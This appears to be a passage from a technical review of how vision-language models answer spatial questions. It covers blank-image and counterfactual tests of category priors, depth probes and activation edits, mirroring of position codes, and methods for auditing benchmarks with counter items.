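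Swapping the names is the simplest test. By the estimate above, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "below" to about 30% of the questions with a grey image. If the names caused those answers, the answers should change to "above" after the swap. Among the other 70%, answers that change to "below" would come from the names, and those that stay "above" would come from the default. Grouping the answers by pair of objects requires several questions per pair, and 376 questions are too few to provide that for many pairs.

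Object names predict little about left and right, so counting a model's answers is often enough to show that it favors one side. Cui and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered "left" to 71.0% of the left-right questions in CV-Bench, although "left" was correct for only 47.8%.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, kept the object names but edited the images so that the same two objects appeared in an unusual arrangement. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 42.0 points lower on these than on pictures of the usual arrangement. Guessing from the names would cause such a gap, but so might a tendency to avoid certain words, because "top" and "bottom" were never the correct answer for the original pictures. The model scored 80.8% when it had to use the same six answer words for coloured shapes, so it could at least use those words.

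To test for a prior, Wang and colleagues replaced the picture with a short caption, such as "A girl carrying an umbrella," but only for questions about which way an object faces. Qwen3-VL-32B answered 42.1% of these questions correctly when the object faced a usual way and 2.7% when it didn't, compared with 16.7% for random guessing. This gap shows a clear prior about orientation. No equivalent figures exist for a prior that shoes appear in the lower half of the picture.

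### The verdict changes with the test

Liao and colleagues also ran Qwen2.5-VL-7B on What'sUp and 3DSRBench, again with two options. The table gives balanced accuracy.

| Test and question | Real picture | Mismatched photograph |
|---|---|---|
| What'sUp, on or under | 99.5% | 47.6% |
| What'sUp, in front or behind | 99.5% | 48.5% |
| 3DSRBench, which object is higher | 56.1% | 54.1% |
| 3DSRBench, which object is closer | 72.8% | 49.4% |

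Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 99.5% on "on" and "under" in What'sUp, which is designed so that a model can't score that high from the objects' names alone. The model therefore follows the picture even when a mug is under a table. *Lost in Space?* reports that GPT-5 and the larger Qwen models also score close to the maximum on What'sUp.

Under the same rules, the height questions in 3DSRBench count as a prior, because the model scores 56% with either the real picture or a grey one. The label means little when the score is so close to 50%, because a model that had no prior and couldn't do the task would produce almost the same result.

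Liao and colleagues propose that models use the picture for simple relations between nearby objects, such as on and under, but rely on priors for real scenes and for questions about the camera's perspective. A result from CV-Bench doesn't fit this proposal well. Cui and colleagues turned the benchmark's photographs upside down, which reverses the correct answer to an up-down question. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right both before and after on 173 of the 267 questions, or 65%. A model that used only the names, or always gave the same word, would never be right both times, and random guessing would be right both times on a quarter of the questions. CV-Bench uses ordinary photographs, so this model often uses the picture to tell up from down in real scenes.

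One explanation is that the model relies on names only when the picture is hard to interpret, which would be a sensible use of a prior. The wording of the questions may also matter. The published comparisons change the pictures, the objects and the wording together, so they can't separate these causes.

A grounded verdict means only that the model needs the picture. A model that judges distance by height in the frame also needs the picture, so it could pass the blank-image test on the 3DSRBench question about which object is closer. The verdict also does not show that the model has found the objects. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026) reports that a model can answer questions about relations correctly even when it fails to locate the objects, and suggests that the rough layout of the scene may be enough.

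### An extra word among the options

The preferred word can also depend on the options given. Ma and colleagues asked nine open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, where one object was relative to another in synthetic scenes. In some cases, a model chose correctly between "left" and "right" every time, but chose "behind" when that was added as a third option.

They rendered 6,000 images, with each of the four relations (left, right, front and behind) equally common. A model got credit for an image only if it answered correctly with the options in every possible order. They then picked out the combinations of model, scene type and answer words in which accuracy was perfect with two options and fell by at least 80 points when a third was added. Of the 648 possible combinations, 55 met these criteria, and they were spread over seven of the nine models.

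| Third option | Average fall in accuracy | Errors that chose the third option |
|---|---|---|
| A spatial word | 97.8 points | 97.7% |
| "Quartz", "violin" or "lantern" | 16.7 points | 1.3% |

The fall of 97.8 points is weak evidence by itself, because the researchers selected cases with very large falls. The comparison with irrelevant words is more informative. Any third option makes the strict scoring harder to satisfy, but answers shifted to the added word only when it was spatial. The probe could still recover the true relation, so the added word hadn't erased the visual information.

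This behaviour differs from a fixed default answer, because the model showed no bias between the original two words. A test that offers only "left" and "right" can therefore miss a preference for "behind". Cutting the options from four to two in the blank-image experiments may have hidden a similar preference. On the original four-option up-down questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose an answer combining two directions 46% of the time, and its accuracy was 26.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Liao and colleagues attribute this to the model's better grasp of left and right, which many of the combined answers include. A preference for particular words could also have contributed.

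### Spatial expectations without a picture

The clearest example of a model guessing from object names comes from *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* (Kancheti, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave ViGoRL, a model trained to reason step by step about space, a blank grey image and a CV-Bench question about where a cave was relative to some trees. ViGoRL described a cave entrance at the bottom of the image and trees higher up, and gave coordinates for both. The researchers attribute this to the general knowledge that caves are usually below trees.

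With grey images in place of the pictures, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 38.6% across 13 spatial tests, about the same as random guessing at 38.8%. Seven of eight reasoning models built from it scored between 41% and 44.5%, so they gained a few points from the text of the questions. Because these averages cover many kinds of spatial question, the gain may have little to do with where objects usually appear.

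Kancheti and colleagues also tested the models with the added option "Cannot determine from the image". Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose it 76% of the time when answering directly and 43% when told to reason first. The eight reasoning models chose it between 6% and 48% of the time. Telling a model to reason first can therefore make it more likely to describe things that aren't in the image. Models may also give some of their answers to blank images only because the usual version of the test has no option to decline.

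Measuring a language model's expectations directly requires separating them from the effects of wording. *Evaluating Language Models as Spatial Priors for Object-Goal Navigation* (2026) asks whether a language model can supply the distribution of likely locations for an object that a robot is searching for. It warns that the probability a model gives to a text depends on the text's form as well as its meaning. A high probability for "the lamp is above the table" might reflect how common the word "above" is. Comparing the same sentence pattern across many pairs of objects would reduce this problem.

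Models can also perform well without an image by reasoning from text rather than guessing. In *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) replaced pictures with detailed descriptions that include distances and angles. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 59.5%, compared with 27.3% for random choice. The descriptions supplied the layout, so the models could work out where things were without knowing where such things usually are.

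## October and November 2026: which signal decides the answer

Liao and colleagues had found that a probe can score well for the wrong reason, since theirs could have picked up the object names from the question. In October 2026, Zou and Marttinen described a probe that read the correct depth order from a model's activations even when the model answered incorrectly, and they tried to rule out similar explanations for the probe's success. In November, Cui and colleagues changed the position code inside the vision encoder and recorded which answers changed with it.

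### Size and height against true depth

Zou and Marttinen asked eleven models from five families which of two objects was closer to the camera. Their rendered scenes show two simple shapes in a room with a checkerboard floor, between 2.5 and 7 metres from the camera and at least a metre apart in depth. The researchers set each object's distance, apparent size and place in the image independently, with 500 scenes in each of four groups:

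| Group | The closer object in the image |
|---|---|
| Consistent | Larger and lower |
| Size conflict | Smaller, at about the same height |
| Height conflict | Higher, about the same size |
| Decorrelated | Equally often larger or smaller, and equally often higher or lower |

On a flat floor, the nearer of two objects with the same apparent size always appears lower, so the nearer object in the height-conflict scenes has to float. This is rare in photographs, so Zou and Marttinen also selected 947 pairs of objects from SUN RGB-D, a collection of indoor photographs with measured depth. In 144 of these pairs, the nearer object is about the same size as the other but higher by at least 7% of the image's height.

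Qwen3-VL-8B answered 94.4% of the consistent rendered scenes correctly and 42.8% of the height conflicts. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B scored 7.4% on the height conflicts, so it named the lower object almost every time. Size and height agree in the consistent scenes, so height alone does not explain the difference between the groups. But height conflicts lowered accuracy more than size conflicts did in eight of the eleven models. Larger models had the same problem, with the 4, 8 and 32 billion parameter versions of Qwen3-VL scoring 34.8%, 42.8% and 45.0% on the height conflicts.

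The effect was smaller in photographs, where Qwen3-VL-8B scored 89.2% on consistent pairs and 75.0% on height conflicts. In the photographs from which Zou and Marttinen chose these pairs, an object that was clearly lower than the other was closer 76.3% of the time, while one that was clearly larger was closer only 58.1% of the time. A model trained on similar photographs would be right more often by relying on height than on size, though this doesn't prove that the models learned the habit this way.

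### A depth readout and its category controls

To read depth from the model's activations, Zou and Marttinen averaged the visual tokens that covered each object. Call the averages $c_A$ and $c_B$. The readout is

$$z = v^\top (c_A - c_B)$$

where $v$ is a direction that a linear probe learned from the decorrelated scenes. A positive $z$ means that object A is closer. For photographs, they fitted $v$ again, using depth estimates from a separate network as labels.

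On the rendered height conflicts, Qwen3-VL-8B's readout was correct in 99.0% of scenes and its answer was correct in 42.8%, so in at least 56% of scenes the readout was right and the answer wrong. At the last token before the answer, probes could barely identify the closer object directly, but they could predict the letter of the correct option with up to 91.3% accuracy on rendered scenes. Information about the correct order therefore seems to reach the point where the model produces its answer.

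In photographs, a probe might do well by learning that cups are usually closer than sofas. Zou and Marttinen tested whether the readout depended on the image by replacing the picture while keeping the question and the token positions the same. These are the results for height conflicts:

| Model and images | Original picture | Grey image | Mismatched picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, rendered | 99% | 63% | 49% |
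| Qwen3-VL-8B, photographs | 82.6% | 40.3% | 40% |
| Gemma-4-12B, rendered | 99% | 32% | 52% |
| Gemma-4-12B, photographs | 83% | 41% | 41% |

The readout clearly depends on the picture. Some grey-image scores are well away from 50%, possibly because the researchers still read the tokens at the objects' original locations, and those tokens carry position information.

But a grey image removes the objects' categories along with their depth. In these models, the image normally comes before the question, and information passes only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the names in the question can't affect the visual tokens. A probe that relied on categories would get them from the pixels, so it would also fail on a grey image.

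Zou and Marttinen's other control addresses categories more directly. In one test, about 92% of the photographed pairs combined two categories that had never occurred together in the probe's training data. The readout was right on 84.4% of these unseen combinations and 84.5% of all pairs. Those figures would be close in any case, because unseen combinations made up nearly the whole test. But they also imply an accuracy of roughly 84% to 87% on the remaining 8%, so memorised combinations added little.

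A probe doesn't need to memorise combinations to use categories, however. The readout can also be written as

$$z = v^\top c_A - v^\top c_B$$

which gives each object its own score and compares the two. If the probe has learned that cups tend to be near and sofas far, it can rank a cup and a sofa that it has never seen together. Testing it on categories entirely absent from its training data would address this. Zou and Marttinen did build a category-only baseline, but it had a prediction for only 8 of the 144 height conflicts and 22 of the 209 size conflicts.

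The rendered scenes avoid this problem because simple shapes have no usual distance from the camera. But the scenes contain haze that thickens with distance, and the probe could have read depth from the haze on each object. A model might encode haze in its activations without having learned that hazier objects are farther away. The 99.0% result would then overstate how much the model had learned about depth.

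### Strengthening the readout

To test whether the depth signal affects answers, Zou and Marttinen made it stronger. In one layer, they added a multiple of $v$ to the tokens of the object that the readout identified as closer, and subtracted the same amount from the tokens of the other object. With $m$ the average length of the token vectors in that layer and $\alpha$ a chosen strength, the changes are

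$$h_A \leftarrow h_A + \alpha m\,\mathrm{sign}(z)\,v, \qquad h_B \leftarrow h_B - \alpha m\,\mathrm{sign}(z)\,v$$

If the readout ranks a mug as closer than a sofa, the edit pushes the mug's tokens further towards "closer" and the sofa's towards "farther". It doesn't use the correct answer, so when the readout is wrong, the edit pushes the tokens in the wrong direction. The researchers chose the edit's layer and strength on separate data. The table shows accuracy before and after the edit.

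| Model | Rendered height conflict | Photographs, height conflict | Photographs, consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42.8% → 71.4% | 75.0% → 80.6% | 89.2% → 87.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 45.0% → 84.4% | 69.4% → 77.8% | 89.2% → 86.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 7.4% → 47.0% | 46.5% → 61.8% | 86.2% → 85.2% |
| InternVL3-8B | 23.2% → 48.6% | 54.9% → 53.5% | 84.6% → 84.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 34.0% → 37.6% | 39.6% → 38.2% | 85.2% → 78.4% |
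| Gemma-4-31B | 46.8% → 57.0% | 52.8% → 47.2% | 86.9% → 78.0% |

In Qwen3-VL-8B, the effect was specific to this direction and these tokens. Random directions left accuracy on the rendered height conflicts at 41.5%, and adding the depth direction at the last token instead gave 47.6%. Reversing the edit moved the answers the other way. Prompting the model to avoid the misleading cues lowered accuracy to 36.0%, and supplying a depth map as an extra input raised it only to 51.8%.

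In photographs, the edit increased Qwen3-VL-8B's correct answers on height conflicts by 8 out of 144. There was little room for more, because the edit pushes answers towards a readout that was right on only 82.6% of these pairs, and the model had already answered 75.0% correctly. That gap of about 8 percentage points compares with 56 in the rendered scenes. Most of the evidence that this model fails to use depth information therefore comes from the rendered scenes, which show floating shapes.

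The difference was much larger for Gemma-4-12B in photographs, where its readout was right on 83% of the height conflicts and its answers were right on 39.6%. Strengthening the readout didn't help. On consistent pairs, the edit lowered the two Gemma-4 models' accuracy by 7 and 9 points. Most of Gemma-4-12B's new errors occurred on pairs where the readout was right, so a wrong readout doesn't explain them. Zou and Marttinen conclude that a readable depth signal influences some models more than others. Gemma-4 may use depth information in another form, or the probe may have found a pattern that barely affects its answers.

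The edit did not improve accuracy on standard depth questions either. Even with a direction fitted to CV-Bench images, it lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on that benchmark's depth questions from 95.7% to 93.5%.

*Discarded or Unreachable?* (2026) found unused position information in image encoders with a different kind of readout, which located objects from the relevance of each image patch and compared their positions. Averaged over ten encoders, it was right on 82.6% of the left-right items in What'sUp and 66.2% of the "on" and "under" items, where guessing gives 50%. The patch features therefore contain enough information to locate many of the objects, but the method itself supplies the patch coordinates and makes the comparison. It shows that a later stage could have recovered the relation. The result is much weaker for the vertical relations that matter most for the category shortcut.

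### Mirroring the position code

When someone mirrors a photograph, the content of the patches, their position codes and the order of the visual tokens all change in relation to one another. Cui and colleagues changed only the codes. In an image $W$ patches wide, they gave each patch in column $w$ the code for column

$$w' = W - 1 - w$$

and left every pixel where it was. On a grid of 32 columns numbered from 0, a patch in column 3 receives the code for column 28. If a model takes left and right from these codes, its answer should match the one it gives for a photograph that has really been flipped.

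On most of the 383 left-right questions in CV-Bench, it did:

| Model | Match with flipped photograph, normal codes | Match with flipped photograph, mirrored codes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.6% | 93.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 6.3% | 89.6% |
| InternVL3-2B | 19.8% | 84.3% |

This effect follows partly from the design of a vision transformer, but its size still shows how little the other sources of direction contributed. Cui and colleagues also mirrored the position numbers that the language model gives to the visual tokens and, in a separate test, the order of the tokens. Neither change altered more than about 3% of the left-right answers. Mirroring the numbers is a weak test for Qwen2.5-VL, because its language model hardly distinguishes neighbouring columns by them. The same edit is much stronger in InternVL3-2B, and it had almost no effect there either.

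In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the codes matter mainly in the four of the encoder's 32 layers where every patch can exchange information with every other. Mirroring the codes in those four layers changed as many left-right answers as mirroring them in all 32. Most of the effect came from the last of the four.

These figures partly reflect disruption, because with only "left" and "right" to choose from, any disturbance that changes a correct answer produces the answer for the flipped photograph. Cui and colleagues therefore also shuffled the column codes at random. Among questions that the models had answered correctly on both the original and the flipped photograph, shuffles that kept the two objects in their original left-right order still changed 17% to 44% of answers, depending on the model. Shuffles that reversed the order changed 19 to 31 percentage points more. The answers thus tend to follow the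 objects' order in the codes, but many also change because the codes are disturbed.

What'sUp offers a stricter test because it has four options. On the left-right questions that the models had answered correctly for both versions of the photograph, mirroring the codes switched between 72% and 95% of the answers to the opposite side. A random switch to one of the other three options would pick the opposite side a third of the time. In the Qwen models, random shuffles mostly produced the opposite side less often than that, so mirroring did more than confuse the models.

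Mirroring the codes also impaired other abilities. The two Qwen2.5-VL models lost 16 and 18 points on counting questions, while a real mirror image did not change their counting scores. They could no longer read single printed words, and about a third of their attempts began with the word's letters in reverse order.

### Up and down depend on more than row codes

Cui and colleagues then compared left-right and up-down questions. They counted an answer as following position if it changed when they mirrored the codes along the relevant axis. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-2B, 77.0% to 89.3% of left-right answers changed, compared with 38.2% to 42.7% of up-down answers. These shares include changes caused by disruption.

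The evidence doesn't establish that the category shortcut explains the remaining up-down answers. Many of them stayed the same when the researchers mirrored the photographs and also matched the model's answer to a grey image, as they would if the model were relying on a prior. But when the researchers turned the photographs upside down, 53.2% of these answers changed in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 20.2% in InternVL3-2B, so the picture had affected the ones that changed. These could still match the grey-image answer because, with two possible answers, a guess made without the picture will often match an answer based on it.

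One possible source is the patches' content. A mug resting on a table looks different from a mug on the floor beneath it, whatever the row codes. To test this, the researchers turned What'sUp photographs upside down but restored each patch's original row code. For "on" and "under", the answer differed from the one for an ordinary upside-down photograph in 36% to 65% of cases, compared with 92% to 98% in the equivalent test for left and right. Content therefore seemed to matter more for "on" and "under". But upside-down photographs often leave the model's "on" or "under" answer unchanged, and a stricter count that allowed for this showed a clear difference only in InternVL3-2B.

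The row codes also mattered more in What'sUp than in CV-Bench. Of the up-down answers that were right on both the original and the upside-down photographs, mirroring the row codes changed 78% to 84% on What'sUp and about 51% to 70% on CV-Bench. Random guessing after a disruption would change about half of the CV-Bench answers. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-2B, however, randomly shuffling the rows or shifting them by half the grid changed fewer answers than mirroring them did, so the rows carry some directional information there. This difference between the benchmarks fits the blank-image results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which also varied with the test.

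Cui and colleagues also swapped the two object names in questions that the models had answered wrongly. A model that guesses from the pair of names should then reverse its answer. The models instead repeated the same word in 64% to 93% of these cases, depending on the model and axis, so most errors do not look like guesses about the pair. Some could still be guesses about one object, for example if a model answers "above" for both a kite and a bird. The test also leaves out cases where the shortcut gives the right answer, which are the majority in ordinary photographs.

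### Height as a depth cue

Changing the row codes leaves the pixels in place, so the image still shows the same distances and answers to depth questions should not change. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, mirroring the row codes changed 43.9% of the answers on 314 CV-Bench depth questions, while mirroring the column codes changed 19.7%. The row mirror changed 51.0% of the answers that had named the higher object as farther and 17.2% of those that had named the lower object as farther. The second group had only 29 answers, but the same pattern appeared in the other half of the questions and, more weakly overall, in Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

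The experiment shows that the model needs intact row codes to use height as a cue for which object is closer, but it doesn't show that mirroring the codes reverses the cue. After mirroring, 95.2% of the answers that changed named the originally higher object as closer, as expected if the model read the new codes as heights. But other rearrangements of the rows, including random ones, gave almost the same figure, 94.0%. Most of the original answers had named the lower object as closer, so simply removing the cue could also produce these results.

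The pattern did not replicate on EmbSpatial-Bench, where the row mirror changed 55.6% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers that followed the height rule and 53.6% of those that did not. This may be partly because Cui and colleagues compared the objects' centres on CV-Bench but their bottom edges on EmbSpatial-Bench. The mirror also changed about half of the originally correct answers on EmbSpatial-Bench's counter items, so it probably damaged more than the height cue.

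Cui and colleagues argue that their models use height without overusing it. On the CV-Bench questions where the rule gave a clear prediction, Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed it 84.9% of the time, and the rule was correct equally often. Matching the frequency is not the same as recognising the exceptions, however. A model that followed the rule on a random 84.9% of questions would be right on only

$$0.849^2 + 0.151^2 \approx 74\%$$

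because it would usually follow the rule on the exceptions too. Zou and Marttinen's conflicts test those exceptions directly.

### From visual tokens to the words of the question

Position information in the visual tokens still has to reach the answer. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that VLMs attach a location signal to the activations of the object words. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (Song, Paperno and Gatt, 2026) traced the route by activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. It used pairs of pictures in which two coloured shapes had swapped places. Copied activations switched the answer at the visual tokens in the early layers, at the object names in the question in the middle layers, and at the last token in the late layers.

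Song and colleagues also edited the location signals at the object names, as if the two shapes had swapped places. At the most effective layer, this reversed the answer in 75% of cases for LLaVA-1.6, 94% for InternVL3.5 and 88% for Pixtral. *Knowing Isn't Always Saying* (2026) reports that such an edit works only along the matching axis and at the correct object word. In ten models, a left-right signal had almost no effect on an up-down answer, and neither did the correct signal when it was placed on another word.

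*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared this route with a direct one from the visual tokens to the answer, using photographs and their mirror images. Left-right answers depended on the activations at the question's text in 98% of synthetic cases and 91% of natural ones. To recognise objects, the model used the visual tokens directly.

These results are compatible with Cui and colleagues' account, in which the encoder's position code supplies the direction and the language model carries it to the answer. They also suggest that a guess based on the object's category, such as where shoes usually appear, could compete with the visual signal at the words where the model combines the object's name with its location in the picture. None of these experiments tested this by comparing objects in usual and unusual places.

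Cui and colleagues found only slight evidence that the language model has the backup described in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*. After they removed the column codes, left-right accuracy on CV-Bench fell to between 48% and 50%. Two of the models still answered some questions correctly for both versions of the photograph, but fewer than 50 per model. On those questions, mirroring the order and numbering of the visual tokens changed about 30% of the answers.

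*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models* (Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig, 2026) gives the language model a larger role, concluding that it rebuilds the image's layout from the order of the visual tokens, with the corners of the image as anchors. Linear classifiers trained to identify each token's row and column worked in the encoder's early layers, mostly failed by its last ones, and worked again partway through the language model. Shuffling all the tokens cut InternVL3.5-8B's score for drawing boxes around objects from 72.6% to 4.7%, but its score for naming the objects fell only from 83.3% to 81.2%.

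The two accounts may describe different tasks. Drawing a box requires exact coordinates, but a left-right question requires only the order of two objects. Randomly shuffling the tokens also disrupts them much more than mirroring, which keeps neighbours together. Even if a linear classifier fails in the last encoder layers, position information could remain there in a form that the language model can use and the classifier can't. Cui and colleagues' largest effect came from the last encoder layer, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the encoder's position information no longer matters at that layer.

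Even with both locations available, the model has to identify which object the question is about. LLaVA-1.6 answered 88.9% of the original questions in Song and colleagues' version of What'sUp correctly, but it answered correctly both before and after the two names were swapped only 81.0% of the time. Song and colleagues found a separate direction in the activations that distinguishes the object being asked about from the reference object. Strengthening it on Subset A of What'sUp raised the share of pairs with both answers correct by about 3 points in LLaVA-1.6 and Pixtral. This result fits the errors that Cui and colleagues found, where the answer stayed the same after a swap, but the small gain suggests that this direction accounts for only some of them.

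A component swap by Cui and colleagues is further evidence that some of the difficulty arises after the encoder. They exchanged components between Qwen2.5-VL-3B and SpatialLadder, a version of it with further spatial training. On CV-Bench's relation questions, the original scored 76.1% and SpatialLadder 84.1%. SpatialLadder's language model with the original encoder scored 85.3%, while the original language model with SpatialLadder's encoder scored 72.0%. Some of the loss in the second hybrid could come from combining components that had adapted to different counterparts during training. The first hybrid shows that this model's answers could improve without a better encoder.

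## Auditing a test and training against the shortcut

An audit starts by scoring the category-only baseline on questions it has not learned from, for example by splitting the test into five parts, as Brown's group did. In the invented test of skies, lamps, footwear and rugs, each category has 250 questions, so the most frequent answer for each category hardly ever changes between parts and the score stays at 94%.

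### Rescoring the invented test

The next step is to separate the 940 consistent items from the 60 counter items and match each counter item with one consistent item from the same category. This leaves the 120 balanced questions described earlier.

| | All 1,000 | Consistent | Counter | Matched 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category-only baseline | 94% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Category on half the questions, true position on the rest | 97% | 100% | 50% | 75% |
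| True position, with 3% random errors | 97% | 97% | 97% | 97% |

The last two models have the same score on the full test but are 22 points apart on the matched questions.

The baseline has to keep the answers it learned from the full test. If it is refitted on the matched questions, leaving out one question at a time, it scores 0%. For example, leaving out one of the five skies in the upper half leaves four "upper" answers and five "lower" answers, so the baseline answers "lower" and is wrong. Keeping each matched pair together when dividing the questions avoids this.

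Matching discards 880 questions, but an auditor can keep them. The auditor scores all the consistent items, weights each category's score by its number of counter items, and averages the result with the score on the counter items. The expected scores are the same as for the matched set, and the estimate for the consistent items is more precise. The estimate for the counter items doesn't improve, because there are still only 60 of them.

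Those 60 counter items are worth rechecking by hand, because errors in the answer key are concentrated among them. If 1% of the key were wrong, a perfect model would score only about 84% on these items.

### How many counter items to collect

For a model whose true accuracy on counter items is $p$, the 95% margin of error with $n$ items is roughly

$$m = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 50% accuracy and 60 items, the margin is about 13 percentage points either way. Halving it takes four times as many items. If 6% of photographs are counter items, as in the invented test, the cost rises quickly:

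| Margin at 50% accuracy | Counter items | Photographs to search |
|---|---|---|
| 13 points | 60 | 1,000 |
| 10 points | 96 | 1,600 |
| 5 points | 384 | 6,400 |
| 3 points | 1,067 | 17,800 |

Sixty items are plenty to distinguish a model that scores 50% from one that scores 97%, but too few for most comparisons before and after training. Suppose nine wrong answers become right after training and three right answers become wrong, raising the number of correct counter items from 30 to 36. A split at least as uneven as nine to three would occur by chance about one time in seven. If the true rates matched this example, with 15% of items changing from wrong to right and 5% from right to wrong, a test would need about 155 counter items to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

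This calculation compares the same questions before and after, which is more sensitive than treating the two scores as separate samples. Cui and colleagues did this for their row and column mirrors on CV-Bench depth questions. They resampled the questions many times and got a range of 17.8 to 30.3 percentage points for the difference between the two. When several questions are about the same photograph, they are not independent, so the auditor should resample whole photographs.

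Published tests can have just as few counter items. One of the two that Min and colleagues split by height had only 65. The total also doesn't show how few items there are in individual categories. The invented test, for example, has only five skies in the lower half.

### Finding the cause of a low score

A score of 75% on the matched questions doesn't show that a model guesses from categories. A model that answers "upper" on a random half of the questions and uses the true position on the rest also scores 75%.

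The measure that Liu and colleagues used for a default to "near" or "far" can separate the two. For "upper" and "lower", the auditor subtracts accuracy on "lower" items from accuracy on "upper" items within each category. These are the differences in percentage points:

| | Sky | Ceiling lamps | Footwear | Rugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category on half the questions | +50 | +50 | −50 | −50 |
| "Upper" on half the questions | +50 | +50 | +50 | +50 |
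| True position, with 3% random errors | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A default answer biases responses in the same direction for every category, while guessing from categories biases them one way for skies and lamps and the other way for footwear and rugs.

Song and colleagues used two further checks that relation questions allow. The first swaps the names in the question, which exposes a model that defaults to one answer but not one that guesses from the names. The second keeps the question and swaps the objects' positions in the picture, so a model with either habit gets one of the two pictures wrong. They built 648 test scenes with two objects each and asked about each pair in both orders, so "left", "right", "above" and "below" were each correct 324 times.

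The blank-image test needs the full set of questions, because the matched set can hide the shortcut. For example, one model in the first table uses the category half the time. If it uses the category for every question when the image is blank, its score on all 1,000 questions falls only from 97% to 94%, which exposes the shortcut. On the matched 120, its score falls from 75% to 50%, so the model would count as grounded under the rules Liao and colleagues used.

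Synthetic scenes test a different possibility, that the model can't do the task at all. Wang and colleagues included pictures of abstract shapes, which have no usual arrangement, and a version of the questions that replaced object names with placeholders such as "target object". A model that does well on these but badly on counter items probably has the ability and doesn't use it. If it fails on both, its results on the counter items are weak evidence about shortcuts.

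| Check, if the model passes | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| High accuracy on counter items | Heavy use of the category | Other shortcuts |
| Right before and after swapping the names | A fixed answer default | Guessing from the names |
| Right before and after swapping the objects' places | Both of these | Distance from height, in depth questions |
| Chance score on the full test without the picture | A score earned from the text alone | Any shortcut that uses the picture |
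| High accuracy on abstract shapes | Inability to compare positions | Behaviour with familiar objects |

For depth questions, the counter items have to contradict the height-distance correlation instead.

### The price of each control

Swapping two objects in a real photograph is difficult. Mirroring the photograph is easy, but it reverses only left and right. Turning it upside down reverses above and below, but makes most scenes look strange. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* used mirrored photographs as counterfactuals (versions of a picture in which the answer is different), so its 1,846 natural relation items had to be left-right questions. It also kept only items that the model answered correctly in both versions. This filter suits a study of how correct answers arise, but it would remove the errors an audit is meant to find.

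Image-editing software can put a lamp below a table and leave the rest of the room intact. But the edit may leave traces, and if only the counter items are edited, a model could fail on them because they look artificial. Wang and colleagues therefore used Google's Gemini to generate or regenerate the consistent images as well, so those are no longer ordinary photographs either. Two people labelled each image without knowing the intended answer, and the researchers kept it only if both chose that answer and approved the image's quality.

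Rendered scenes give exact positions and as many counter items as needed, but they can exaggerate a failure. Qwen3-VL-8B failed far more of Zou and Marttinen's height conflicts in rendered scenes than in photographs. The researchers note that the conflicts in the photographs were less extreme and that they couldn't control the photographs' other properties. Photographs are therefore better for estimating how often a model fails in ordinary use, and rendered scenes are better for finding out why.

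### What a remedy has to show

Training can raise accuracy on counter items without improving a model's use of the picture. Suppose a model learns to give the opposite of the usual answer on half the questions and the true position on the rest. It would score 100% on the 60 counter items of the invented test and 50% on the 940 consistent ones. Its score on the matched questions would be 75%, the same as before training reversed its bias. VQA-CP had the same weakness, since models could do well on it by avoiding the familiar answers.

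A convincing remedy has to raise accuracy on counter items without a comparable loss on consistent ones, and researchers have to report both results. The test should also include object categories and kinds of pictures that were absent from the training data. The model doesn't need to stop guessing when it gets a blank image, since it then has no other information.

Zou and Marttinen applied a similar standard when they chose the settings for their activation edit. For each setting, they measured how much of the accuracy lost to size conflicts the edit recovered, did the same for height conflicts, and ranked the settings by the smaller of the two results. They excluded any setting that did not meet their accuracy limit on consistent items. The same rule would work for choosing between training methods.

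### Reversed pictures and coordinates in 2024

In *CounterCurate*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2024) trained models on pairs of pictures with opposite spatial relations. They started with Flickr30k Entities, a collection of captioned photographs with boxes around the objects, and wrote two captions for each pair of objects, such as "a table is above a towel" and "a table is below a towel". They then made a second picture to fit the false caption. For left and right, they mirrored the photograph. For above and below, they swapped the centres of the two boxes and generated a new picture with GLIGEN, which places objects in given boxes.

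Some reversals made odd instructions, so the researchers had GPT-4 rewrite them. For example, "A street is above a young child" became a street raised on a bridge. They split the questions in the resulting dataset, Flickr30k-Positions, four to one between training and testing. Random guessing would get 50% of the questions right.

| | Left-right, before | Left-right, after | Above-below, before | Above-below, after |
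|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 50.6% | 75.9% | 52.8% | 91.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 61.8% | 95.7% | 56.7% | 96.2% |

CLIP scored between 56% and 63% on "above" and "below" when trained with only the reversed captions or only the reversed pictures, and 91% when trained with both. Kamath and colleagues had found that reversed captions alone made CLIP's training fail, so supplying a picture for each caption may have solved that problem.

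The test partly controlled for the category-position correlation in CLIP's case. CLIP had to choose between the same two captions for both the original picture and the reversed one, so guessing from the object names alone would get exactly one right. LLaVA-1.5 chose between the captions for what Zhang and colleagues call the ground truth image. If that means only the original photographs, LLaVA-1.5 could have scored better by guessing from the object names.

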